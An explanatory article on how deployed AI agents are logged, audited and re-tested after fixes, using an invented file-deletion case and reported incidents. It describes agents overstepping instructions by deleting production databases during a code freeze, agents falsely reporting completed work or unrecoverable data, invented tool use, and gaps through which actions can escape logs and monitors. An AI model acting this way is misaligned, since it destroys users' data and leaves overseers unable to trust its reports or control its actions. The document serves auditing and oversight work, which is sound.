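# Action-level evidence for deployed AI agents: logging, replay and re-testing after a fix

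## The evidence an agent leaves and how a fix is re-tested

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions over several steps. It consists of a language model, which reads and produces text, and a harness, the software around the model. At each step, the harness gives the model its context, executes the model's tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is a structured request for an action, such as running a command or refunding an order. An episode is one run of an agent from the start of a task to its end, and the log is the stored record of the episode's steps, including the tool calls, their arguments and their results. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" for the log and "scaffold" as another word for the harness.

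AI agents with the right tools can delete files, send email and issue payments. When an agent does damage, someone has to work out what it did, fix the agent and test whether the fix works. The agent's own account is the easiest evidence to get, but it is often unreliable. Action-level evidence is the record of the agent's tool calls and their effects on files, databases and accounts.

A small invented case will serve throughout. A user asks an agent to delete the files in a folder named *drafts* and to leave everything else alone. The folder holds two text files and a shortcut to a lease, which sits in another folder, *contracts*. The log has four steps:

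| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | list *drafts* | plan.txt; notes.txt; lease (shortcut to contracts/lease.txt) |
| 2 | delete drafts/plan.txt | done |
| 3 | delete drafts/notes.txt | done |
| 4 | delete contracts/lease.txt | done |

The agent then tells the user that it has emptied *drafts* and changed nothing else. Both claims are false, because the shortcut is still in *drafts* and the lease is gone.

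### Report, log and state check

The final message shows what the agent told the user, but very little about the drive. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review tasks that they could complete, and used the tool records to determine which files reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, at least one file never reached the model. Of the final responses in those runs, 80.4% either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap, although nothing in the prompts told the agents to lie or pressured them. These percentages describe work left undone, and an agent that oversteps its instructions may report differently, so they do not carry over to the lease.

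Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, started with the state of the database after the agent had finished. Among failed customer-service episodes in two domains, airline and retail, 45 to 48% ended with the agent claiming a success that the database did not show. On AppWorld, a simulated collection of personal apps, the share was 75.8% of the failures in which the agent had filed an explicit status, though with models as old as GPT-4-Turbo. In a telecom domain, where a simulated user could check the state independently, the share was 3%. This suggests that an independent check may reduce false claims of success, but the result comes from one domain, and Advani calls for tests in more domains before treating the link as causal.

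The log is better evidence because the harness records each call as it happens. Step 4 shows that the model requested the deletion of contracts/lease.txt and that the tool returned "done". Without the results column, the log would show only the request, which the drive might have refused for lack of permission. Even with that column, a badly written tool can return "done" when nothing has happened. Unclear results also make the agent's report less reliable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that after a failed call, agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, and that the rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response flagged the failure.

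Gaps in a log matter as much as errors. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database call that is "covered" but not "recoverable" because nobody stored its arguments. A log of three deletions without their paths would not show the lease at all. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched only when a line unique to it appeared in a tool's output, since a path or a command alone does not prove that the agent read anything. They also had to collect the separate session records of subagents, to which a main agent hands part of its work.

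A state check inspects the files, database or account that the agent acted on, independently of the agent's report. Anthropic's example is a flight-booking agent that tells the customer the flight is booked, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the invented case, someone looks in *contracts* and finds no lease. A colleague or a synchronisation program could have removed the file, so an earlier copy of the drive is needed to show that the lease was there when the episode began, and step 4 of the log is needed to link its absence to the agent.

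A state check also covers only what the checker inspects. Someone who opens only *drafts* will find two files missing and a broken shortcut. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found the same problem when they repeated recorded AppWorld episodes. In four cases, the printed outputs and the automatic checker's verdict matched the original, but rows in the phone database differed. Some actions leave the state unchanged. If the agent had emailed the lease to a stranger, the drive would look untouched, and only the log or the mail server could reveal it.

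Checking the state is a safer way to find out whether a change took effect than having a second model read the log. Advani tried five such judges with five styles of prompt on the customer-service episodes, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The judges took confident closing language as a sign of success. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) got better results from its judge, which caught, for instance, an agent that wrote in a welcome email that the employee handbook was attached when its tool call had no attachment. That contradiction was in the arguments of a single call.

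### Four questions about one failure

Together, the log, the state check and an earlier copy of the drive can establish what happened. They do not show why it happened, whether a fix changes what the agent would do in the same situation, or how often the failure still occurs in use.

The shortcut at step 1 may have led the model to make the wrong deletion at step 4, but the order of events in the log doesn't establish that. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that one cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure by reading a finished log. In one collection of attacks on agents that they measured, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the labelled test tasks delivered the attack that way to begin with, so the first figure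 doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses.

Their remedy is to freeze the state partway through the episode, change only the suspect part of the history, and let the same agent continue. For the lease, that means restoring the drive and presenting the listing without the shortcut's target. *ReplayRCA* (2026) instead replaces one recorded action, lets the same agent continue, and compares the outcome with a placebo that keeps the original action. The placebo is needed because an agent that gets a second chance may succeed by luck.

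If the repaired agent sees the same listing and does not delete the lease, it has passed a test of only one shortcut in one folder. Its users have other folders with different quirks, and how often it still deletes the wrong thing there can be estimated only by running many varied episodes or monitoring it in use. The number of clean episodes needed to bound the rate of a rare failure is calculated later.

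### Three ways to repeat an episode

In a recorded replay, some or all of the outputs come from the log and the rest are generated live. If the log supplies every output, the four steps repeat exactly without calling the model, so the replay tests only the software between the steps. If the log supplies the model's four requests and the delete tool runs live on a copy of the drive, the replay tests the tool.

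Re-running an agent's recorded code can give a different result even when no model is involved. Liu and Lu re-ran the recorded code of 71 failed AppWorld episodes. Under the declared settings, 42 matched the original in printed output, database changes and verdict. When they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 matched. Of the 29 mismatches under the declared settings, 25 first differed in the text of a login token's expiry, and 24 of those still had the same database changes and verdict as the original. The other four had different phone records.

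Resampling gives a model the recorded context up to some point and has it produce a new next step. Here the tester would supply the instruction and steps 1 to 3, ask for step 4 a hundred times, and count how often the answer names the lease. No tool runs, so the method uses few resources and can't harm the drive. But the count covers only step 4, and an agent that leaves the lease alone there might still act on it at step 6.

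In a re-run, the agent works live again in a restored or reconstructed environment. The tester puts back the two text files, the shortcut and the lease, ideally from a snapshot (a saved copy of the environment's state), and repeats the instruction. The agent chooses every step and its deletions take effect, so the tester can see what happens if it chooses differently.

The weak point of replay is restoring the environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored byte-identical snapshots of an environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed script in place of the model. The continuation differed from the original live run in 9 of 24 states at a 5% failure rate and in 20 of 24 at a 20% rate. The snapshot lacked the current position in the random-number sequence that decided which calls would fail. Once they saved and restored that position, every divergence disappeared. Five copies from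 the same snapshot had agreed with one another in all 24 states, so a tester who compared only the copies would have missed the problem. The differences never changed the final grade in this test, and their effect on a real model's behaviour has not been measured.

Re-runs of the fixed agent mean little without re-runs of the old one. The reproduction rate is the share of re-runs in which the unchanged agent repeats the original failure. If the unchanged agent deletes the lease one time in ten, a fix that does nothing will still produce ten clean re-runs in a row about 35% of the time.

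### Why a second run can differ from the first

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each position it computes a probability for every candidate token, and the serving software draws one. The path to the lease may have been an unlikely draw at step 4. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less probable tokens, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one.

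Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make a model's output repeatable in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to arithmetic. Computers round numbers to limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. That order depends on how many requests the server processes together, which depends on how busy it is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digits is enough to change which one the model picks. In the study, asking the same question 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With routines that keep the order of additions fixed regardless of load, all 1,000 answers were identical,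 but the model ran somewhat slower.

A customer of a hosted model cannot control the server's load, and fixing the random seed may not make replies reproducible. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports a case where the first three replies to byte-identical requests with a fixed seed were three different programs.

Chawla and Koul (2026) point out in *Chronicle* that tools read outside state that has since changed, and that retries and routing alter how many times a step runs. If nobody has restored the lease, step 4 returns an error on the second attempt, which puts the agent in a situation it never faced before.

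Small differences between runs grow because every token and tool result becomes context for the next step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 episodes on a set of 500 software-repair tasks, running each set-up ten times. The share of tasks solved by the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce this variation, and runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. *ContractBench* (2026) found more consistent results. All three runs gave the same result for 86.6% of its model-task pairs, and the disagreements clustered on a few tasks where timing matters. However, a failure that occurs in one run in ten has a 73% chance of not appearing in any of three runs, and two runs can earn the same grade by different routes.

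A test of an agent can pass today and fail tomorrow with nothing changed. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that developers may be unable to tell whether such a failure comes from a defect, chance in the model's sampling, or the environment.

### Which re-test suits which fix

The owner of the drive could have the model retrained to respect the limits of a folder. It would be easier to add a sentence about shortcuts to the instructions or change the harness. The owner could also leave the agent unchanged and add an external guard that allows a proposed tool call, refuses it or stops the episode.

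A gate is the easiest to test because it takes a proposed call as its input, and the log contains many of those. The tester feeds it the four recorded calls and expects it to refuse the last and pass the others. However, the log has no record of what the agent would have tried after a refusal, which might be to move the lease into *drafts* and delete it there. Telling the agent about the gate can also change what it does before it reaches the gate. *agent-risk* (2026) found that agents whose prompt announced a gate aborted more often than a replay of logs from unwarned agents had predicted. A monitor, which reviews or scores an agent's actions for risk, can also be tested on recorded steps. It is often a model itself, so each step needs more than one score.

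If a fix changes the model, the new model has to be run, because replaying the recorded outputs would only reproduce the old model's step 4. Resampling step 4 with the new model gives a quick first answer, and re-runs show the rest of the episode. The same applies if the fix changes the instructions, but in that case steps 1 to 3 were also produced under the old instructions, and the agent might have begun differently under the new ones.

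Some changes to the harness require running the model again, while others can be tested by replaying a recorded call. If the listing now prints the full path of every shortcut, the model's input has changed, so the model has to be run again. If the delete tool now moves files to a recycle bin, replaying the recorded call at step 4 is enough to test the change, and the lease should appear in the bin.

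## Coding agents whose reports did not match the record

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building a web app with an AI agent from Replit. Replit's platform lets people create software by describing what they want. Nine days into the project, the agent deleted the production database, which held the live business data. SaaStr counted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles in it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when the software must not change, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

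Replit had no means of enforcing the freeze. Its apps also used a single database for development and live data at the time, so an agent working on the app could reach the business's live data.

### What the agent said about recovery

In posts of 18 July that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He then reported that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) wrote that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credited Replit with the recovery.

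The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes, so checking the guide would have cast doubt on the agent's answer. But the guide described only what the feature should do, and someone had to restore this database to show that it was recoverable.

It is less clear why the agent gave a false answer. SaaStr wrote that the agent "lied" (the quotation marks are SaaStr's), but also that it had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis told IT Brew that the agent had "hallucinated" (*How reversible is an agentic mistake?*). The successful restore proves that the answer was false, but not whether the agent intended to deceive. SaaStr also accused the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, but gave no tool calls or database records to support this.

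The false claim that the deletion could not be reversed spread anyway. Analytics India Magazine repeated it and reported that the AI's "own logs" confirmed it. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-written entry in a public collection of AI incidents, lists "permanent data loss". A count of irreversible incidents based on such entries would wrongly include this one.

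### What Replit changed

Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that Replit would give each app separate development and production databases and limit the agent to the development database by default. Replit would also add one-click restore and a planning-only mode, in which users can talk to the agent without risking their code or data. To address the false answer about recovery, it would require the agent to consult Replit's documentation. The separation of databases was in beta when heise online's *Artificial intelligence* covered it, and Replit expected it to reach all users within weeks. Replit's current guide, *Development and production*, describes a separate production database for every published app.

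No one seems to have published a re-test of these changes. SaaStr reviewed them without reporting a test, and wrote that the agent would now "presumably" describe the recovery options accurately. It also doubted that planning-only mode would enforce a code freeze. Purvis told IT Brew that Replit had fixed the false answer by making the agent search the documentation, but gave no test results.

Replit could test the separation of its development and production databases without running a model. A tester would send the original delete command from a development session and check that the production database still had its rows. The agent's answer about recovery is harder to test because it depends on what the model writes. The tester would have to delete a database many times, ask the agent each time whether the data can be restored, and compare each answer with the result of an attempted restore.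 The old agent would need the same test, since Lemkin's case is a single false answer and doesn't show how often the agent gave one.

The correct answer about rollbacks has also changed since 2025. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, a rollback now excludes the database unless the user selects it, and restoring a production database requires a separate procedure. An agent that had learned to say "yes, a rollback will bring your data back" would pass a test based on the 2025 incident but mislead a user today.

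### PocketOS

In April 2026, another coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. According to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account of what reached its servers.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote for Railway that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine and used it to call *volumeDelete*, which deletes a storage volume. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, and Railway's server accepted the request as it would have from any other program. This part of the account does not rely on what the agent reported.

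PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, thought the backups had been deleted with the volume. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane (2026) wrote that his most recent recoverable backup was three months old. The deletion had also made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, so someone who distrusted the agent and checked there would still have wrongly concluded that they were gone. Railway did recover the database, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was running again with all its data.

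Railway then changed its API so that deletions are delayed for 48 hours and can be undone in that time, as was already the case in the dashboard. API deletions had previously taken effect immediately. Abdelwahab wrote that the problem "can't happen moving forward" but reported no test of the change. An easy test would be to send the same API call to a disposable volume and then undo the deletion.

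A successful test would show that the damage is now reversible, but not that Cursor's agent has become less likely to delete a volume. The continuous testing against real-world cases that Abdelwahab mentioned was of the Railway Agent, an assistant built into Railway's own dashboard, whereas Cursor's agent made the call that deleted PocketOS's data.

### Why a confession is weak evidence of cause

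When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it wrote what he called a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. Replit's agent had responded similarly when Lemkin pressed it. Tom's Hardware reported that it said it had "panicked" and run database commands without permission.

People ask an agent for an explanation partly because reading its log takes a lot of work. For *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), two researchers labelled every step in 96 episodes of agents browsing the web, which took roughly 20 hours. The episodes averaged about 12 steps, of which only about three were needed to trace or check the final answer. The proportion of needed steps may be different in coding sessions, but those sessions can be far longer.

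When an agent confesses to a deletion, the model generates the confession token by token from its context, which by then includes its instructions, the deletion that broke them and the user's angry question. That context is enough to produce a convincing confession. Lemkin's question had even named the deleted database. The harness never recorded a reason for the deletion, so the model has none to look up.

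A different model that had deleted nothing could probably write much the same confession from the same transcript. Asking several uninvolved models to explain the deletion would be a useful control. If they gave the same explanation, the agent's own version would add nothing to the log. The agent might be describing its earlier processing correctly, but a reader couldn't tell from the confession alone. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which models' explanations did not faithfully reflect the process behind their behaviour, even in highly capable models.

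An agent's confession can also exaggerate the damage. Replit's agent admitted to having "destroyed all production data", but the data turned out to be recoverable. In SaaStr's account, the agent "panicked" after its database queries came back empty and then ran the destructive commands. SaaStr treated the panic as part of the cause, although the only evidence for it came from the agent, which had been wrong about the rollback.

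The log should show whether the empty queries occurred. If they did, a tester could restore the database and let the agent continue from the same point repeatedly, with empty results in some runs and rows in others. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call for this kind of experiment. If the agent deleted the database far more often after empty results, that would be good evidence that they contributed to the deletion, but not that the agent literally "panicked".

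The same caution applies to PocketOS. According to Crane, the agent was trying to fix a mismatch between credentials. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* warned readers to be skeptical of the details because some came from the chatbot itself. Abdelwahab also wrote that the agent had decided deletion was a reasonable step, but cited nothing the agent wrote before the call. Text from before the call would be better evidence because the outcome and the user's reaction could not have shaped it, though it could still leave out whatever drove the choice.

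### False reports beyond the two incidents

Researchers had seen models invent actions before either deletion. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for running code. When users challenged these claims, the model tended to invent more details to defend them. In one conversation it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. The harness alone is enough to disprove such a claim, because a model without a code tool cannot have called one, whatever its answer looks like.

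Agents in 2026 have the tools, and their false reports have become harder to spot. The file reviews that Smyth and colleagues tested are the closest match, because the agents did real work and then claimed to have done more. Advani's failed customer-service episodes are more serious, because the agent claimed success when the database showed otherwise. Both studies show that the problem has persisted after o3, but neither repeats Transluce's set-up, so they can't show whether newer models invent actions less often.

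A false report can also become the basis for later work. In AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a group of agents emailed charities about a tool they had made. One charity, Heifer, replied that it could not accept their request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but "validated" it. Tens of emails later, it claimed that a senior director at Heifer had tested the tool. The agents had Heifer's original reply but kept relying on the summary.

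### Work that nobody checked

Most reports by coding agents are never tested as severely as in Lemkin's rollback. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, measured how often an agent finishes without any check. They analysed 45 sessions of real work, recorded between April and October 2026, in which a developer used the agent mode of Microsoft's Copilot in the code editor VS Code. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next, a shorter unit than a whole task. Of the 2,336 episodes, 893 involved changes to code.

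The researchers' software looked for a check after the last change to the code. Running, compiling or testing the changed program counted as a check, as did opening the resulting page in a browser. The software found no check in 224 of the 893 episodes (25.1%).

To check the software's labels, Khan inspected two random samples of 30 episodes each, without knowing the overall result he was supposed to reach. The labels were correct for 25 of the 30 episodes marked unverified (83.3%) and 29 of the 30 marked verified (96.7%). Applying those rates to all 893 episodes gives about 187 correctly flagged as unverified and 22 that the software missed, for a total of 209, or 23.4% (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). The interval is wide because the samples were small.

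The share of episodes counted as unverified depends heavily on what counts as a check. The first version of the software classed 42.1% of episodes as unverified, largely because it missed informal checks. Of the checks the final version found, only 4.5% were formal tests, while 40.3% were runs of the changed program or a related script. Khan had at first dismissed some of these informal checks himself. He also found an opposite error that remained in the final version, which had counted copying a file to a server as a run of the program.

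Copilot's agent also keeps a to-do list and marks items as completed. Khan and Kumar K S examined 322 items that the agent marked as completed after making edits. For 186 of them (57.8%), the software found no check between the edits and the completion mark. The audit covered episodes rather than to-do items, so this figure is not corrected for the software's errors.

The study measures how often the agent's record lacked independent evidence for its claims, not how often the agent was wrong. In the invented example of the *drafts* folder, the agent deleted plan.txt and never checked that it was gone, so the deletion counted as unverified even though it had worked. If the agent had listed *drafts* after its last step, its work would have counted as verified, even though the lease was missing from another folder. The software did not record whether a check passed, so even a failed test counted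 as verification. It also could not detect checks that the developer made by hand outside the agent.

The sample is also narrow. All 45 sessions came from Khan's own workstation at Intel, and he designed the rules and judged the samples himself. Khan and Kumar K S present the result as a pilot rather than an estimate for coding agents in general. They compare it with *AgentLens*, which found problems in 10.7% of successful runs on a standard set of software-repair tasks. Those problems included blind retries and repeated regressions as well as missing checks, so the two percentages measure different things.

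In the same study, 40 of 3,548 requests to edit a file never succeeded, so a log that stored only the requests would show 40 edits that the agent never made.

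## What a log must contain to support an audit

An auditor uses a log to answer a particular question, such as whether the agent deleted anything outside *drafts*. The log is sufficient only if the developer chose, before the incident, to record the relevant events in enough detail. In 2026, researchers proposed several ways to measure how well a log helps auditors answer such questions. The European Union's AI Act requires some logging but leaves most of the details open.

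### Coverage and fidelity

Nian and colleagues distinguish between covered and recoverable actions and define a measure for each: the Action Coverage Rate (ACR) for missing actions and Record Fidelity (RF) for missing details. Both apply only to actions that a rule might concern, such as tool calls, file operations, database queries and approvals.

ACR = relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions

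RF = (r₁/f₁ + r₂/f₂ + … + rₙ/fₙ) ÷ n

In the formula for RF, n is the number of relevant actions that appear in the log. For each of these actions, f is the number of fields needed to reconstruct what it did, and r is the number of those fields the log contains.

Suppose an agent takes ten actions, and the harness logs all ten but loses the arguments of four. ACR is 10/10, or 1.0. RF depends on which fields the auditor requires:

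| Fields required for each action | Score of the six complete entries | Score of the four without arguments | RF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, arguments, result, time | 4/4 | 3/4 | (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.75) ÷ 10 = 0.90 |
| Tool, arguments | 2/2 | 1/2 | (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.80 |

Two companies with identical logs could report different RF scores if they used different lists of fields, so a score means little without its list. Nian and colleagues also don't say how high either score should be.

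The average also doesn't show which details are missing. RF is 0.90 whether the four incomplete entries are folder listings, where the loss may not matter, or deletions, where nobody can tell what the agent deleted. For cases like the deletions, Nian and colleagues add a third verdict, "undecidable", to "comply" and "violate". One of the six complete entries might still prove that the agent broke the rule, but the log could not prove that the agent followed it.

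An auditor often needs the context of an action too. In Nian and colleagues' example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent sends a modified version after a person approves it. A log with only the final email would make the run look ordinary. The log should also show who delegated the task and at which step any harm occurred, since the timing of the harm determines whether a guard could have acted in time.

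Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, for security flaws with a program from their own group. The scan produced 617 findings, 269 of them rated critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. The researchers did not measure ACR or RF on any working agent.

This is weak evidence about logging, because a project can have insecure tools and still record every call. The raw count may also include many false alarms. A later version of the program produced 680 findings when it scanned the AI assistant OpenClaw, then classed 615 of them as likely false positives. Of the 617 findings for the six projects, 134 were in the highest confidence tier.

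Their review of earlier research is more direct evidence. None of the approaches they compared covered everything they wanted from a record: the actions, their context, the rules in force, who was responsible, and protection against undetected changes. Only two offered that protection. The review covers only what published work specifies, and commercial products may keep better records internally.

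### Comparing the log with an independent record

ACR is difficult to calculate in practice because the auditor must know how many actions the agent took, and can't get that number from a log that may be missing some. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, addresses this problem using a claim that companies commonly make: "Every external action is logged."

To check an agent's log, the auditor needs a second record that the agent does not write and that every relevant action must reach. If the agent sends email, this could be the log of the mail gateway, the server that all outgoing mail passes through. Each entry in the agent's log needs the arguments that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient and the attachment, and an identifier that lets the auditor match it to the gateway's entry.

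The auditor must then compare the records in both directions. They look up every logged email at the gateway to see whether it was sent, and check every delivery the gateway recorded against the log to see whether the log is complete. The 40 failed edits in Khan and Kumar K S's study changed no files, so an auditor could find them only by starting from the logged requests, not from the changed files.

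In Zhao's invented example, the gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account in March, while the agent's log shows three. The log has a valid signature, but that doesn't prove that every email was logged. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway recorded only the account, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent's log is incomplete until another record identifies the sender.

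Railway's account of the PocketOS deletion relied on this kind of record, but Railway could see only what reached its servers. If the agent had also deleted files on the user's computer, Railway would have had no trace of it.

Even a perfect match in both directions does not prove that the log contains every external action. The agent could have uploaded the lease to a file-sharing site without using the mail gateway. Zhao illustrates this with two possible histories that leave identical records, one in which the agent did only what the records show and another in which it also took an action by an unrecorded route. An auditor who reads only those records must give the same verdict in both cases, so "every action is logged" would be wrong in one of them.

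Ruling out unlogged actions requires evidence that the agent had no route around the gateway. The firm could block all other outgoing traffic, but someone would then have to check that the block worked. Disproving the claim that the log is complete is easier, because it takes only one external action that the agent demonstrably took and that is missing from the log.

Approvals also need an independent record. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's chat interface logged that a user had confirmed an email to a press address. The firm's rule required prior approval naming the recipient and attachment, but the separate server that issues these approvals had none. The log entry showed only that the interface had registered a confirmation under the user's account. Even a proper approval would not show what the person giving it understood.

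Zhao assumes that the second record is accurate and outside the control of the team under audit, which may not hold when one company runs both the agent and the gateway. The method is untested, but Zhao cites an experiment that supports the basic idea. Researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a harness's log of its own activity. An integrity check of that log caught none, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

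Draft standards don't yet require enough detail. A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force sets a minimum of seven fields for an agent's audit record. According to Zhao, these include the requested action but not its arguments, such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could have an ACR of 1.0 and still not show what happened to the lease.

### Scoring the evidence behind a claim

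Two teams can report the same safety test result even if one kept everything its monitor received and the other kept only the final score. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) proposes a reconstructability metric that measures whether a recorded run contains enough information to reconstruct the decision that a safety claim depends on.

The metric covers eight properties of a decision:

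- the action itself
- the permission in force
- what the monitor saw
- the policy and its version
- who or what was responsible
- whether someone could replay the decision
- whether the evidence is enough for the specific claim
- whether the record would reveal that the model knew it was in a test

Each property has a fixed list of required elements, and its score is the share of those elements that the record contains. For the action, the elements are the tool, its arguments, the result and the resulting change of state. If the record of a deletion lacks only the arguments, it scores 3/4 for the action.

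The headline figure is the lowest score among the properties that the claim depends on. If a record had complete information about seven properties and none about permission, the average would be 0.875, but the headline figure for a claim that the agent acted with permission would be 0. This improves on RF for settling a particular claim, though the score for each property still gives every element equal weight. A deletion recorded without its path gets 0.75 for its action, even when the auditor needs the path.

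Solozobov's published results do not test this design. They come from simpler software that marks twelve fields as present (1), partial (0.5) or missing (0) and takes the average:

| Recorded run | Present | Partial | Missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public coding-agent session | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 |
| Public web-research run | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 |
| Log from the test harness Inspect, with a stand-in for a model | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.667 |
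| Synthetic example | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.833 |

The two public runs have the same score but different gaps. The coding session had no identified scorer or monitor. The web-research run had an identified scorer, but its raw messages and tool calls were incomplete. The scores also include information that did not come from the runs. Of the three fields marked present for the coding session, only one came from the recording. The person doing the scoring supplied another, and the third was the software's own statement of what the evidence could not support.

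None of the four recordings met the conditions for replaying a decision with something changed, such as a permission. The three that were not synthetic lacked the exact model version. Solozobov concludes that such a replay would be undefined for these runs and did not attempt one. That conclusion is a little strong, because the software checks only some of the design's conditions and nobody had prepared the public recordings for replay. But the missing model version is a serious gap for anyone testing a fix. Without it, a tester can't be sure of re-running the unchanged agent, and so can't measure its reproduction rate.

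Four hand-picked recordings are weak evidence about agent logs in general, and Solozobov chose the required fields without outside validation. The metric also doesn't measure whether the agent behaved safely, so a complete record of a harmful deletion would score well.

### Successes that nobody can confirm later

A log may record every action and still not have enough information to confirm that the agent succeeded. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) ran agents in simulated office software where a fact changes during the task. In a clinic task, the agent reads where a session will take place, the software then moves the session, and the agent has to book a suitable appointment.

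To judge an agent's booking, an auditor needs to know what the agent saw and when the record changed. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 15 of 16 tasks when the confirmation page showed the new location, but in none of 16 when the page showed nothing extra. A log of only the agent's clicks would not distinguish these two situations. Kadu and colleagues therefore stored the page that the software served separately from the observation that the harness delivered to the model. Even a record that the observation was delivered doesn't prove that the model took it into account.

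After each run, separate code re-checked the verdict using the stored evidence. This check could not fully verify any of the 46 successes counted in the team's earlier experiments. The agents may well have succeeded in all 46 cases, but whether a booking was correct depended on which appointments were free at the time, and the stored records did not include that.

With better records, the separate code could check more of the later results. It agreed with the original verdict in all 51 clinic runs, 20 of which were successes. It could reconstruct which appointments were available, but still had to assume that the booking fitted the user's calendar. In the insurance task, it could check every condition for success, and it agreed with the original verdict in all 24 runs for each of three models.

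This agreement is not fully independent, because the same team wrote both sets of code and both read the same stored evidence. Kadu and colleagues also had an outside AI agent, which had not seen their code, produce 39 deliberately corrupted records. Their checks accepted 12 of these as clean and wrongly rejected 3 of 16 sound records. A simple log check accepted 30 of the corrupted records. The researchers dispute 19 of the expected answers in that test, so the error rates are uncertain.

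One research team designed its software for auditing and still initially failed to save a necessary fact. A company that designed its logs for debugging may well have larger gaps. The proportion of verifiable successes in that one project, however, doesn't apply to deployed agents.

Saving the relevant state at the end of an episode would close some gaps in the log. In *VeriCUA* (2026), an agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video, and two other automated judges passed the run. The app's media store showed the extra clips. In another case, the app's playback database showed that the agent had succeeded, although both of the other judges had marked the run as a failure. The verifier made these checks on the live machine after the episode, but for older recordings it had only the stored screenshots and logs.

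### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including some in hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and machinery, and AI can be high-risk when it is part of a product covered by those laws. A general coding agent would usually fall outside both lists, so the duties would probably not have applied to the agents involved in the Replit and PocketOS deletions.

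The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. In the text adopted in 2024, five articles matter most here:

| Article | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring its operation |
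| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise |
| 20 | Provider | If the system appears to breach the Act, immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it; if it presents a risk, investigate the causes and inform the authorities |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months with the same exception, suspend use if the system may present a risk, and report risks and serious incidents |
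| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, investigate them and take corrective action |

A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider must report the incident once it has established a likely causal link to the system, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

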